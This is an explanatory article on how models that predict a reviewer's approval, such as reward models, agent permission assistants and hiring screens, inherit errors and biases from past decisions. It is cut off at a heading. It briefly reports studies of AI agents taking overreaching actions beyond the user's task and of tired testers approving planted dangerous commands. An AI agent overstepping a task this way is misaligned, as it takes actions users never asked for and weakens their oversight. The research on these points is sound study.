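# Bias in models that learn human approval from a reviewer's past decisions

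## Models that predict a reviewer's approval

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a reviewer would approve an item they have not yet judged. It learns from a decision record, which contains the reviewer's past decisions and any information saved about each item. The reviewer can be a person answering permission requests on a laptop, a recruiter reading résumés, a conference committee, or a group of paid annotators whose decisions are stored together. Organisations build these models because human review is slow and the number of items to review keeps growing. Some show the prediction to the reviewer as advice, while others let it decide routine cases. Developers of language models use it to train another model.

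A record of approvals and rejections reflects more than the reviewer's preferences, because reviewers also overlook things, get tired, and favour some items for reasons they would not defend. A model that fits the record well will reproduce some of the resulting errors. Others mostly cancel out over many decisions, and a few grow larger in training or in use. These kinds of error are hard to tell apart because the record doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

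Reward models, the best-known kind of approval predictor, score a language model's answers by how much human raters would like them, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. In hiring, *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes screening tools that learn from a firm's historical data and rank new applicants, mostly to decide who gets a first interview. In peer review, *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether an anonymised machine-learning paper will be accepted or rejected. It was right for 68% of submissions to the ICLR conference in a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

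### What goes in and what comes out

Let x stand for an item: a permission request, a résumé, a paper. Let D stand for the recorded decision, with D = 1 for an approval and D = 0 for a rejection. Let P stand for the target preference, the preference that the predictor should track, with P = 1 if the item deserves approval by that preference and P = 0 if it does not. The predictor takes a description of x and returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates

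Pr(D = 1 | x),

the probability that the reviewer approves an item with this description. (Pr means probability throughout, so that P stays free for the preference.) The people who deploy the predictor usually want Pr(P = 1 | x) instead. The two can come apart, since people decide against their own preferences for all sorts of ordinary reasons, haste among them.

The designer chooses what counts as D. Li and colleagues used recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, and their main models predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. They also built a model that copied the recruiters' choices. Strictly speaking, only that model predicts approval. The main models predict a later outcome, although that outcome includes another decision by the firm. For the small group of hires with performance ratings, the main models' scores matched performance more closely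 than did those of the model that copied recruiters, but Li and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when a developer wants to be consulted. The agent represents each action it proposes as 13 numbers, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity, and how often the developer approved or denied earlier actions. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what the agent does. If the score is above the upper threshold, the agent proceeds silently and lists the action only in the summary at the end of the session. If the score is between the two thresholds, the agent proceeds and shows a one-line notice. If it is below the lower threshold, the agent stops and asks. Engineers set the initial weights, which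 change after every approval or denial, so after five approvals of changes to a utility file, the agent asks about that file less often in later sessions.

### Accept/reject decisions and pairwise choices

Hedwig learns from the simpler of the two usual forms of training data, in which each row holds one item and one yes or no. In the other form, pairwise choice, the reviewer compares two items side by side and picks the better one. The record shows which item the reviewer picked, but not whether either was good.

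Most reward models learn from pairwise choices. For them, an item x is a prompt together with one answer, and the reviewer compares two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard way to turn such choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. Every item gets a score r(x), which can be any number, and the probability that the reviewer picks x₁ over x₂ is

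Pr(x₁ chosen over x₂) = exp(r(x₁)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂))).

Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the formula gives 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The model expects the reviewer to pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give exactly the same probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x₁)) shows why:

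Pr(x₁ chosen over x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x₁) − r(x₂)))).

Only the difference between a reward model's scores matters, so a score of 12 alone doesn't mean "good enough".

Training starts with the recorded choices and adjusts the model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the reviewer picked the answer with the score of 2 and 1.31 if the reviewer picked the other. If reviewers preferred one kind of answer to another in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting scores are about one point apart, regardless of why the reviewers chose as they did. The calculation uses only D, not P.

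A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the whole answer into a single numerical score. Developers can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the language model being trained more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well.

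Annotators sometimes grade answers on a scale, say from 1 to 5, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* the most common practice is to keep only which answer scored higher, so a 5 against a 2 looks the same as a 4 against a 3. Pooling decisions from many annotators also makes it unclear whose preference P represents. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven publicly available reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, so the scores do not reflect all groups equally.

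### A predictor of permission decisions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicts individual users' approvals and tested it in enough detail to show what the usual accuracy figures mean. AI agents are language models that can operate software tools on someone's behalf. They need personal data to do this. Booking a flight, for example, takes a name, a date of birth and a card number. If the agent asks about every piece of data, it saves the user little effort. The paper therefore proposes a permission assistant that learns from the user's past answers and then answers for the user.

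To collect a record of decisions, the researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and asked them to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, in areas such as travel, finance and health, about whether the assistant could pass certain data to certain tools. For each piece of data, participants chose one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. In five of the 20 questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need. Every question had a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

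The predictor has two parts. One is an off-the-shelf language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives a description of the user (age range, education, gender, attitudes to privacy and AI) and a list of the user's earlier decisions, each with the request, the tool and the type of data. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. The other part is collaborative filtering, a common technique in recommendation systems, which guesses a user's missing answers from those of people who made similar decisions in other cases. When the filter is confident enough, its guess is added to the language model's prompt, for instance that the tax tool should not get the user's Social Security number. The final prediction therefore rests partly on other people's decisions. The language model also tended to follow the filter's guesses when they were wrong, so a mistake that similar users share can affect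 the prediction for someone who never made it.

Wu and colleagues kept only the firm answers, "always share" and "never share", and dropped participants who had given firm answers to fewer than five questions. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. The researchers held back a fifth of the questions at a time and checked the model's predictions against the answers to those questions. The combined model agreed with 85.1% of the decisions. People had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a rule that allowed everything would have agreed with 69.3%. Without any record of the user's past decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly lower than that rule's, though it correctly predicted about 69% of the refusals and the rule would have predicted none. A history of one to four questions raised accuracy to 77.7%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the user's own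 record, and a short record was enough to get much of it.

The paper's abstract also gives 94.4% accuracy for "high-confidence predictions", but this covers only the 25.9% of requests that reached a confidence threshold of 0.91. The other 74.1% would go back to the user. An assistant using that threshold would make about a quarter of the firm decisions for the user and get roughly one in eighteen of those wrong. Everyday use would be harder, because the test left out all "ask me next time" answers, and firm answers made up only about 45% of the total on average.

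Accuracy also varied widely around the average, both between people and between kinds of data. The model predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but its mean accuracy was 69.7% for the fifth of users with the lowest accuracy. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. The model predicted decisions about hobbies and fitness goals perfectly, but its accuracy for payment details was only 59.1%, mostly because it predicted that people would refuse when they had been willing to share.

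All of these percentages measure agreement with D, and the same study gives good reason to doubt D. Wu and colleagues compared participants' answers with a list of the data each task required. No participant answered appropriately for every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the pieces. Granting too much was more common than granting too little. At least once, 97.0% of participants shared something unnecessary, and 91.1% withheld something the task needed. When the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time, despite the warning. Even when they had correctly judged the data unnecessary, they shared it more than a third of the time.

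The researchers' list is not the same as P. A person who withholds a child's name from a booking tool may know that the tool requests it, and Wu and colleagues interpret much of the withholding as deliberate. Oversharing is harder to explain as deliberate, at least when the person believed a false claim about what the task required. If a predictor copies a grant based on such a belief, the test counts it as a success, and if it refuses on the user's behalf, the test counts it as an error. Accuracy on past decisions is therefore a poor test of whether a predictor tracks what people want.

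The problem extends beyond one questionnaire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the permission prompts they saw for overreaching agent actions, depending on which version of the permission system they had. A decision record from any of those versions would contain many approvals that a predictor should not learn.

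### Where the errors in a record come from

Errors get into a decision record from three main sources: consistent bias, blind spots and fatigue.

A consistent bias is an error in the same direction each time the same kind of item appears. Li and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which recruiters at elite professional-services firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash.

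A blind spot is a feature or kind of case that the reviewer could not see or regularly failed to notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Fatigue changes how reviewers judge the same item. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of coding-agent prompts in which paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

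## What a reviewer decided and what the reviewer prefers

If a tester blocks a dangerous command early in a session and approves one just like it 50 prompts later, the two decisions cannot both express the same preference. Anyone who trains a predictor on them needs to know which one it should follow, and "what the reviewer wants" is too vague to settle it. The target preference P has at least four possible definitions: the decision the reviewer would make today, the reviewer's considered judgement, the written rule the reviewer applies, and the outcome the rule is meant to achieve. These usually agree on easy items but can differ on hard ones.

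### Four targets and one request

At a hypothetical software company, one reviewer decides who gets access to internal data. Late on a Friday, a contractor asks for two days' access to the customer billing records to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. To keep customer data from leaking, the company has a written rule that contractors may see it only while their confidentiality agreement is in force. This contractor's agreement expired on Thursday, and the renewal still needs a signature.

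If the model is meant to predict the decision the reviewer would make today, it should predict rejection, because this reviewer is tired and turns down most contractors on a Friday without opening the ticket. The reviewer's past decisions are a direct measure of this target, and the accuracy figures for Wu and colleagues' permission assistant refer to it. It is also the right target for a manager who only wants to forecast how many requests will be approved.

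A considered judgement is the decision the reviewer would make on a second look at the same item, with enough time, rest and information. On Monday morning, with the ticket open, the reviewer would approve because customers are losing money, the contractor built the billing system, and the renewal is a formality. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) use "preferences" in nearly this sense, to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

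The written rule also leads to rejection, but because the renewal is unsigned, which the reviewer didn't notice on Friday. Once the renewal is signed, the rule permits access but the tired reviewer still refuses, so a predictor that copies Friday's decisions only appears to have learned the rule. Baseball has a similar gap between the rule and the decisions. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires actually call is shorter, wider and roughly oval. Kleinberg et al. point out that a robot umpire trained on umpires' calls would learn the oval.

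The outcome that matters to the company is whether customer data leaks. If the contractor would have fixed the fault and no data would have leaked, the request deserved approval by that standard, but the company can find this out only by granting it. Outcomes can also leave out some of the reviewer's concerns. An employee who looks up a neighbour's bills leaks nothing, but the reviewer would still object. Where outcome data exist, though, they can reveal errors that can't be seen from the decisions alone. Developers of algorithms that assess knee pain usually train them to predict a clinician's judgement of the knee, not the patient's pain. Kleinberg et al. cite evidence that clinicians more often miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients.

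If a developer never chooses a target, the target defaults to today's decision, because training fits D. The other targets can conflict even when nobody is tired or careless. For this reason, the permission experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used two separate standards: whether the participant's task required an action, and whether the participant wanted the agent to take such actions without asking. For example, paying for an airport ride that the participant requested is part of the task, but the participant may still want to approve the payment.

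### Why decisions alone cannot separate preference from bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a record of a reviewer's decisions, however long, would not reveal the preference behind the errors.

1. A person's decisions depend on what the person wants and on how the person gets from wants to decisions.
2. An observer sees only the decisions.
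3. For any set of wants at all, there is some way of deciding that turns those wants into exactly the decisions observed.
4. So the decisions, however many there are, rule out no set of wants.
5. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, and the sensible one is probably more complicated.

It follows that an observer who wants to learn a person's preferences must add an assumption that the observations don't supply.

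Let P now stand for the reviewer's preferences over all possible requests, D for the reviewer's decisions on all of them, and g for everything that turns preferences into decisions, including reasoning, habits, biases and lapses of attention. Then D = g(P). Armstrong and Mindermann call g the planner and P the reward function. They assume that D is known completely, including what the reviewer would do in situations that have never arisen, so more observation could add nothing. To prove the third premise, let g be the process that ignores preferences and always produces D. Then D = g(P) holds for every P, so the decisions don't rule out any preferences.

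Scientists often handle this kind of difficulty with Occam's razor, preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the hypothesis. Any explanation of the reviewer's decisions must contain enough information to generate them, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Three bad explanations come close to that minimum. In the first, the reviewer has no preferences and decides by reflex. In the second, the reviewer wanted exactly what they decided, every time. In the third, the reviewer wanted the opposite of every decision and failed every time. More generally, any sensible account can be changed so that the reviewer has the opposite preferences and chooses whatever satisfies them least. The decisions stay the same and the program gets only slightly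 longer.

A sensible account is longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a sensible account is longer is weaker than the rest of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is one character long.

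In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, both explanations of a player's decision are plausible. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only with one particular pair of tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably lacks the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The call fits both preferences, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting those hands already requires assumptions about how people behave.

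Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions rule out absurd readings, such as that a reviewer wants the opposite of every decision, but the practical difficulty is that several sensible readings remain.

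### Thirty per cent and ten per cent

Suppose the reviewer at the software company rejects 30% of contractors' requests and 10% of employees' requests, and the two groups ask for similar things. The difference has at least three possible explanations.

| What the reviewer prefers | Contractors' requests that deserve rejection | Employees' requests that deserve rejection | Errors in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
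| More caution with contractors | 30 in 100 | 10 in 100 | None |
| Equal treatment, as strict as with employees now | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 contractors' requests wrongly rejected |
| Equal treatment, as strict as with contractors now | 30 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 20 in 100 employees' requests wrongly approved |

Under every reading, the reviewer rejects 30% of contractors' requests (Pr(D = 0 | contractor) = 0.30) and 10% of employees' requests (Pr(D = 0 | employee) = 0.10). In the second row, for example, 10 of every 100 contractors' requests deserve rejection, and the reviewer rejects those 10 and 20 of the 90 that deserve approval, for a total of 30.

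A larger record only makes the estimates of those two rates more precise. With 1,000 requests from contractors, the margin of error on the 30% is about 2.8 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. Each new decision is equally probable under all three readings, so someone who at first thought the readings equally likely must still think so after a million decisions.

The choice of row matters a great deal to the people who make the requests. If the reviewer prefers caution with contractors, a predictor that copies the record makes no mistakes by treating them differently. If the second row is true, the same predictor wrongly refuses a fifth of all contractors' requests. If a developer corrects for the second row when the third is true, the corrected predictor will approve 20 bad requests in every 100 from contractors and will still approve the 20 bad requests from employees.

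There are three ways to distinguish what a reviewer prefers from what the reviewer decided. Each adds something the decisions lack: an assumption about how people make mistakes, a second look by the reviewer, or a stated rule.

### Assuming how people err

The most common assumption, which is also built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that people are right on average and their errors are random. If this were true, errors would favour neither contractors nor employees, and the 20-point gap would have to reflect the reviewer's preference. The assumption needs no extra data, but it treats every consistent bias as something the reviewer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that this kind of inference goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake.

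A developer can instead specify the bias by assuming that the reviewer's preferences do not depend on who employs the person asking, so that the gap is due to bias. This rules out the first row of the table, but the developer needs a further assumption to choose between the other two rows or pick a rate between them. A wrong assumption of this kind can do more harm than none, because the system will then infer the wrong preferences with high confidence.

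Kleinberg et al. think that such assumptions should come from psychology. They call the task an inversion problem because the goal is to infer a mental state from data that contain only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, recording more echoes would not help. They argue that behavioural data also need a theory, but that engineers overlook this because the meaning of a click or a diagnosis seems obvious.

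Their imaginary example is a smart pantry that learns what someone eats and restocks it. The owner used to buy only small bags of crisps, knowing they would finish a large one in an evening. The pantry detects that the crisps run out quickly and orders bigger bags. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but the owner would rather not have it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour fail to reflect them when psychological biases affect decisions.

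The best evidence in *The Inversion Problem* comes from an audit of Facebook by a team that included two of the paper's four authors. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The audit found that Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. When the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see the posts, they valued these friends' posts about as much as posts by friends from their own group. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the explanation that users' quick, automatic choices carried a bias they did not endorse.

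The audit also suggests giving more weight to deliberate behaviour when measures disagree. A click, for example, takes less thought than reading an article to the end, so a developer should trust it less. A company can also survey a small sample of users about what they want and use the answers to interpret the much larger record of clicks. Search engines have had some success with a similar correction. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on results near the top partly because of their position, and engineers improved the rankings by allowing for this.

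Kleinberg et al. acknowledge several limits to this approach. They know of no formal techniques that combine psychological models with machine learning to solve inversion problems. Slower behaviour may be less biased but not free of bias, and estimating what someone would choose with full deliberation requires a mathematical model of the bias, which psychologists mostly have not built. They also say that no direct evidence comparable to the Facebook audit shows harm from algorithms that automate expert judgement. Their proposal does not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes that deliberate choices are closer to what people want. That assumption is itself normative, though many people would accept it.

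### Asking the reviewer to look again

Considered judgements can separate the readings of the contractor example because they add data that the original decisions do not contain. Suppose the company asks the reviewer to decide a sample of old requests again, with time to think. If the reviewer prefers caution with contractors, the rejections should stand. If the reviewer prefers equal treatment at the employees' rate, about two-thirds of the contractors' rejections should become approvals. If the reviewer prefers equal treatment at the contractors' rate, the contractors' decisions should stand, but about 22% of the employees' approvals should become rejections.

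The method cannot detect a bias that the reviewer still holds after reflection. A reviewer who distrusts contractors just as much when reconsidering will confirm every rejection. If the target is the reviewer's considered judgement, that distrust is part of the preference. Calling it an error requires a different target, such as a company rule on equal treatment.

The judgments people make on a second look can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people reported about their own values, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Kleinberg et al. note that automatic responses can be substantially better than deliberate ones in a predictable setting, after long practice. An experienced reviewer's quick refusal may draw on knowledge that the reviewer cannot put into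 words later.

A more basic difficulty is that the reviewer may have no preference. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people give answers that look almost random when asked the same question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They come from people who have no real opinion but want to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. By contrast, someone with a constructed preference has relevant concerns but forms a judgement from whichever ones the question brings to mind, so rewording the question can change the answer.

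Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both in two datasets of human ratings: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They looked for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. That figure may overstate the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers as well as matching prompts, and a person may reasonably score two different answers differently.

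The strictest test left 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. In one case of constructed preference, the annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could see as balanced or as evasive. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all ratings, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

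The clearest evidence in PluriHarms comes from three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 comparisons and within 15 points of each other in 70.8%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

The paper's best-known number is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports that, in simulated panels of five annotators, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts together out of about 150, and the main text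 does not explain which. If it combines both counts, removing inconsistent annotators has a smaller effect than the abstract suggests.

In the same analysis, the more consistent annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes the ratings in one direction instead of cancelling out. But they measure inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, compared with that person's usual spread, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could look inconsistent. The repeated ratings are better evidence that unstable answers exist, and nobody has yet shown how much unstable answers affect the models trained on them. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better than another, and leave open whether filtering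 or reweighting would improve a reward model.

For an approval predictor, non-attitudes mean that P may have no value for some items. A developer who has never thought about whether an agent may reorganise a folder will still click one button or the other, and asking them to reconsider may create the preference it was meant to measure. Repeating the question reveals some of these cases, but it doesn't detect the bias in the contractor example, because a consistently biased reviewer gives the same answer each time.

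### Asking for the rule

A reviewer could also write the preference down. A company policy of treating contractors and employees alike would rule out the first row of the table, and a policy that listed the grounds for rejection might show which of the others applies. But people often avoid committing themselves. In the permission experiment, 35 participants set standing rules for an agent before supervising it. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which leaves the decision for later. The other 26, of which 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", gave a predictor something definite to learn.

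Some caution about "never" was sensible because the rules were broad and participants did not know which actions were coming. The "never" rules did block 11 actions that the task required. But the rules' breadth does not fully explain the caution. Every action that involved private information went beyond the task, so "never" would not have blocked anything required, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for those actions.

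Participants' earlier answers also differed from their later decisions. Before the experiment, they had marked example actions as automatic, ask first or never. They later reviewed 56 actions that overstepped the task and matched an example they had themselves marked "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have approved these carelessly, or the details of the case may have changed their minds, and the study cannot distinguish the two. A predictor trained on the approvals and one trained on the earlier answers would give different predictions for exactly these actions, and neither record is obviously the better guide to P.

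People apply even firm rules less mechanically than one might expect. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 paid online workers from each of two groups judge every item. One group never saw the code and answered only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to any of the three. The other group read the code and judged whether the item broke it.

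In all four settings, the people who checked facts produced more verdicts of a violation than the people who applied the rule, which suggests that applying a rule involves more than checking facts. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of meals, and on 63.3% of the meals that people disagreed about most.

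Part of this difference could come from the method of counting. If each of three questions draws a mistaken yes 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will appear to break the code. But the people who knew the code also reported fewer of the individual features, for 11 of the 12 features across the four codes. Missing context doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the researchers told a third group what the facts were for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, and its answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. Zewe, in *Study*, an MIT news article, quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not test why the difference arises. Balagopalan guesses that people are generally more lenient when they judge a violation than when they describe what they see.

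Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. In every setting, the model trained on factual labels found more violations than human judges did. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely train on factual labels because they are cheap and easy to reuse, although they could find few public descriptions of how companies collect labels. The software company would have the same problem if it paid annotators to mark which requests came from contractors and which involved customer data, then rejected every request with both marks. Its predictor would probably reject requests that its own reviewers, given the same rule, would approve.

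## How a consistent bias passes from past decisions to the model

A reviewer's bias against a group can lower or raise the scores that a model gives that group, depending on how the developer trains the model. Rambachan and Roth (2020) found this using a mathematical model in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. The usual "bias in, bias out" warning, that a model will repeat the reviewer's unfair treatment of a group, is therefore right for only some ways of training.

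### A higher bar for one group

Rambachan and Roth mainly use the example of police officers deciding which pedestrians to search, and they extend their results to hiring, lending and college admissions. The same model applies to the software company's contractors. Suppose contractors and employees deserve equal treatment, but the reviewer is too strict with contractors.

Each request has a recorded description x, but the reviewer also notices things that aren't recorded, such as how clearly the person explained the job on the phone. The reviewer uses both to estimate the chance that the request will turn out well. Let Y = 1 if it does, meaning that the person uses the data only for the stated job, and Y = 0 otherwise.

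The biased reviewer approves an employee's request if the chance that Y = 1 is at least c, but holds contractors' requests to a higher threshold, c + t. A larger t means a stronger bias. Economists call this taste-based discrimination because the reviewer acts as if approving a contractor had an extra drawback. Dislike may cause the bias, but a misperception would have the same effect.

The company learns Y only for the requests that the reviewer approved, since nobody can observe what a refused contractor would have done with the data. Researchers call this common problem selective labels. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and a firm never sees the work of someone it did not hire. Developers can sometimes fill part of the gap by using outcomes from lenient reviewers, who approved cases similar to those that strict reviewers refused.

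In an invented example, 1,000 contractors and 1,000 employees send requests that look identical on paper. In each group, 700 people explain the job clearly, and 95% of them would use the data properly. Another 200 give a middling explanation, and 85% of them would. The last 100 are vague, and only half of them would. Each group therefore has 885 good requests. The reviewer requires an 80% chance of proper use from employees and a 90% chance from contractors, and so approves 900 employees and 700 contractors. This matches the rejection rates of 10% and 30% in the earlier example.

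### Three things to predict

A developer with this record can train a model in at least three ways. The table gives the score each model would assign to a request with this description.

| What the model predicts | Cases used in training | Score for employees | Score for contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision, D | All requests | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| The outcome, Y | Approved requests only | 92.8% | 95.0% |
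| The outcome, with Y = 0 filled in for refused requests | All requests | 83.5% | 66.5% |
| (True share of good requests) | | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The model of decisions inherits the bias. Its score is the share of requests that clear the bar, and a higher bar can only reduce that share. The whole difference here comes from the 200 contractors with middling explanations, who would have cleared the bar for employees but did not clear the higher bar for contractors.

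The model of outcomes favours contractors, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. Contractors had to pass a stricter test than employees, so those who were approved were better on average. Of these 700 contractors, 665 (95%) used the data properly, compared with 835 of the 900 approved employees (92.8%). The model has no record of the phone calls, so it attributes the better results to being a contractor.

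The proof makes the same point in general terms. Let m be the average chance of a good outcome among contractors with description x, and let v be the amount by which the reviewer's private information moves one person's chance above or below m. Then

Pr(Y = 1 | x, contractor, approved) = m + (average of v among contractors with m + v ≥ c + t).

In the example, m is 88.5%, and v is +6.5 points for a clear explanation, −3.5 for a middling one and −38.5 for a vague one. When t rises, the people with the lowest remaining v drop out, so the average of those left can't fall. With t = 0, the formula gives 92.8%, the same as for employees, whose score doesn't depend on t. With t = 10 points, it gives 95%.

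The ordinary result returns when a developer fills in missing outcomes with zeros. Rambachan and Roth note that this is common in some medical applications, where developers count untested patients as not having the disease. In the example, 170 of the 200 contractors with middling explanations would have used the data properly, but the record now lists all 200 as failures, so the contractors' score falls from 83.5% to 66.5%.

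The three models differ in how the reviewer's bias reaches them. In the first and third, the bias changes the label that the model learns to predict. In the second, the labels are correct, and the bias changes only which people are in the training data.

"Reversal" describes how the score moves as the reviewer becomes more biased, so a model that shows it isn't necessarily fair. If contractors really did misuse data more often than employees, the outcome model could still score them lower. The outcome model also overrates contractors by 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 for employees.

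Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, worked out when those errors matter to a firm that hires from a disadvantaged group using a prejudiced predecessor's data. The model of outcomes and the model of decisions earn the firm the same profit at exactly one level of prejudice. Below that level the model of outcomes earns more, and above it the model of decisions does. The extremes suggest why. If the predecessor hired everyone, the outcome data cover everyone and give the true chances, while a model that copies the decisions would hire everyone again. If the predecessor hired only a few outstanding people from the group, a model trained on their results overrates all the others and makes bad hires. A model that copies the decisions hires almost nobody, which hurts good applicants but costs the firm less than many bad hires would. Profit is therefore a poor guide to which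 model treats people better.

### Approval predictors learn the decision

An approval predictor belongs in the first row of the table. It estimates Pr(D = 1 | x), so any consistent bias that lowers the approval rate for a kind of item lowers its predicted approval by the same amount. Wu and colleagues' permission assistant works this way, and so does a model that predicts which papers a conference will accept.

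Pairwise choices give the same result. Suppose raters judge answers by quality but give a fixed bonus to those in a formal style. When a formal and an informal answer are equally good, the raters pick the formal one 60 times in 100. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then favour the formal answer by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. The bonus becomes part of the score, and more data would not remove it.

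Training on outcomes instead, as in the second row, is often impossible. A reward model's training data include no later event that shows whether the preferred answer was better, and a user who lets an agent read a calendar may never find out whether that was a mistake. Where outcomes do exist, they can depend on further decisions. For example, the main hiring models of Li and colleagues predicted whether interviewed applicants would get job offers. If recruiters set a higher bar for one group when choosing interviewees, the model could favor that group, because its interviewees would be stronger than average. If the people who made the offers were biased, the model would inherit their bias, because the offer is part of the label. Both could happen in the same firm, and the net effect could go either way.

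### A simulation with stop-and-frisk records

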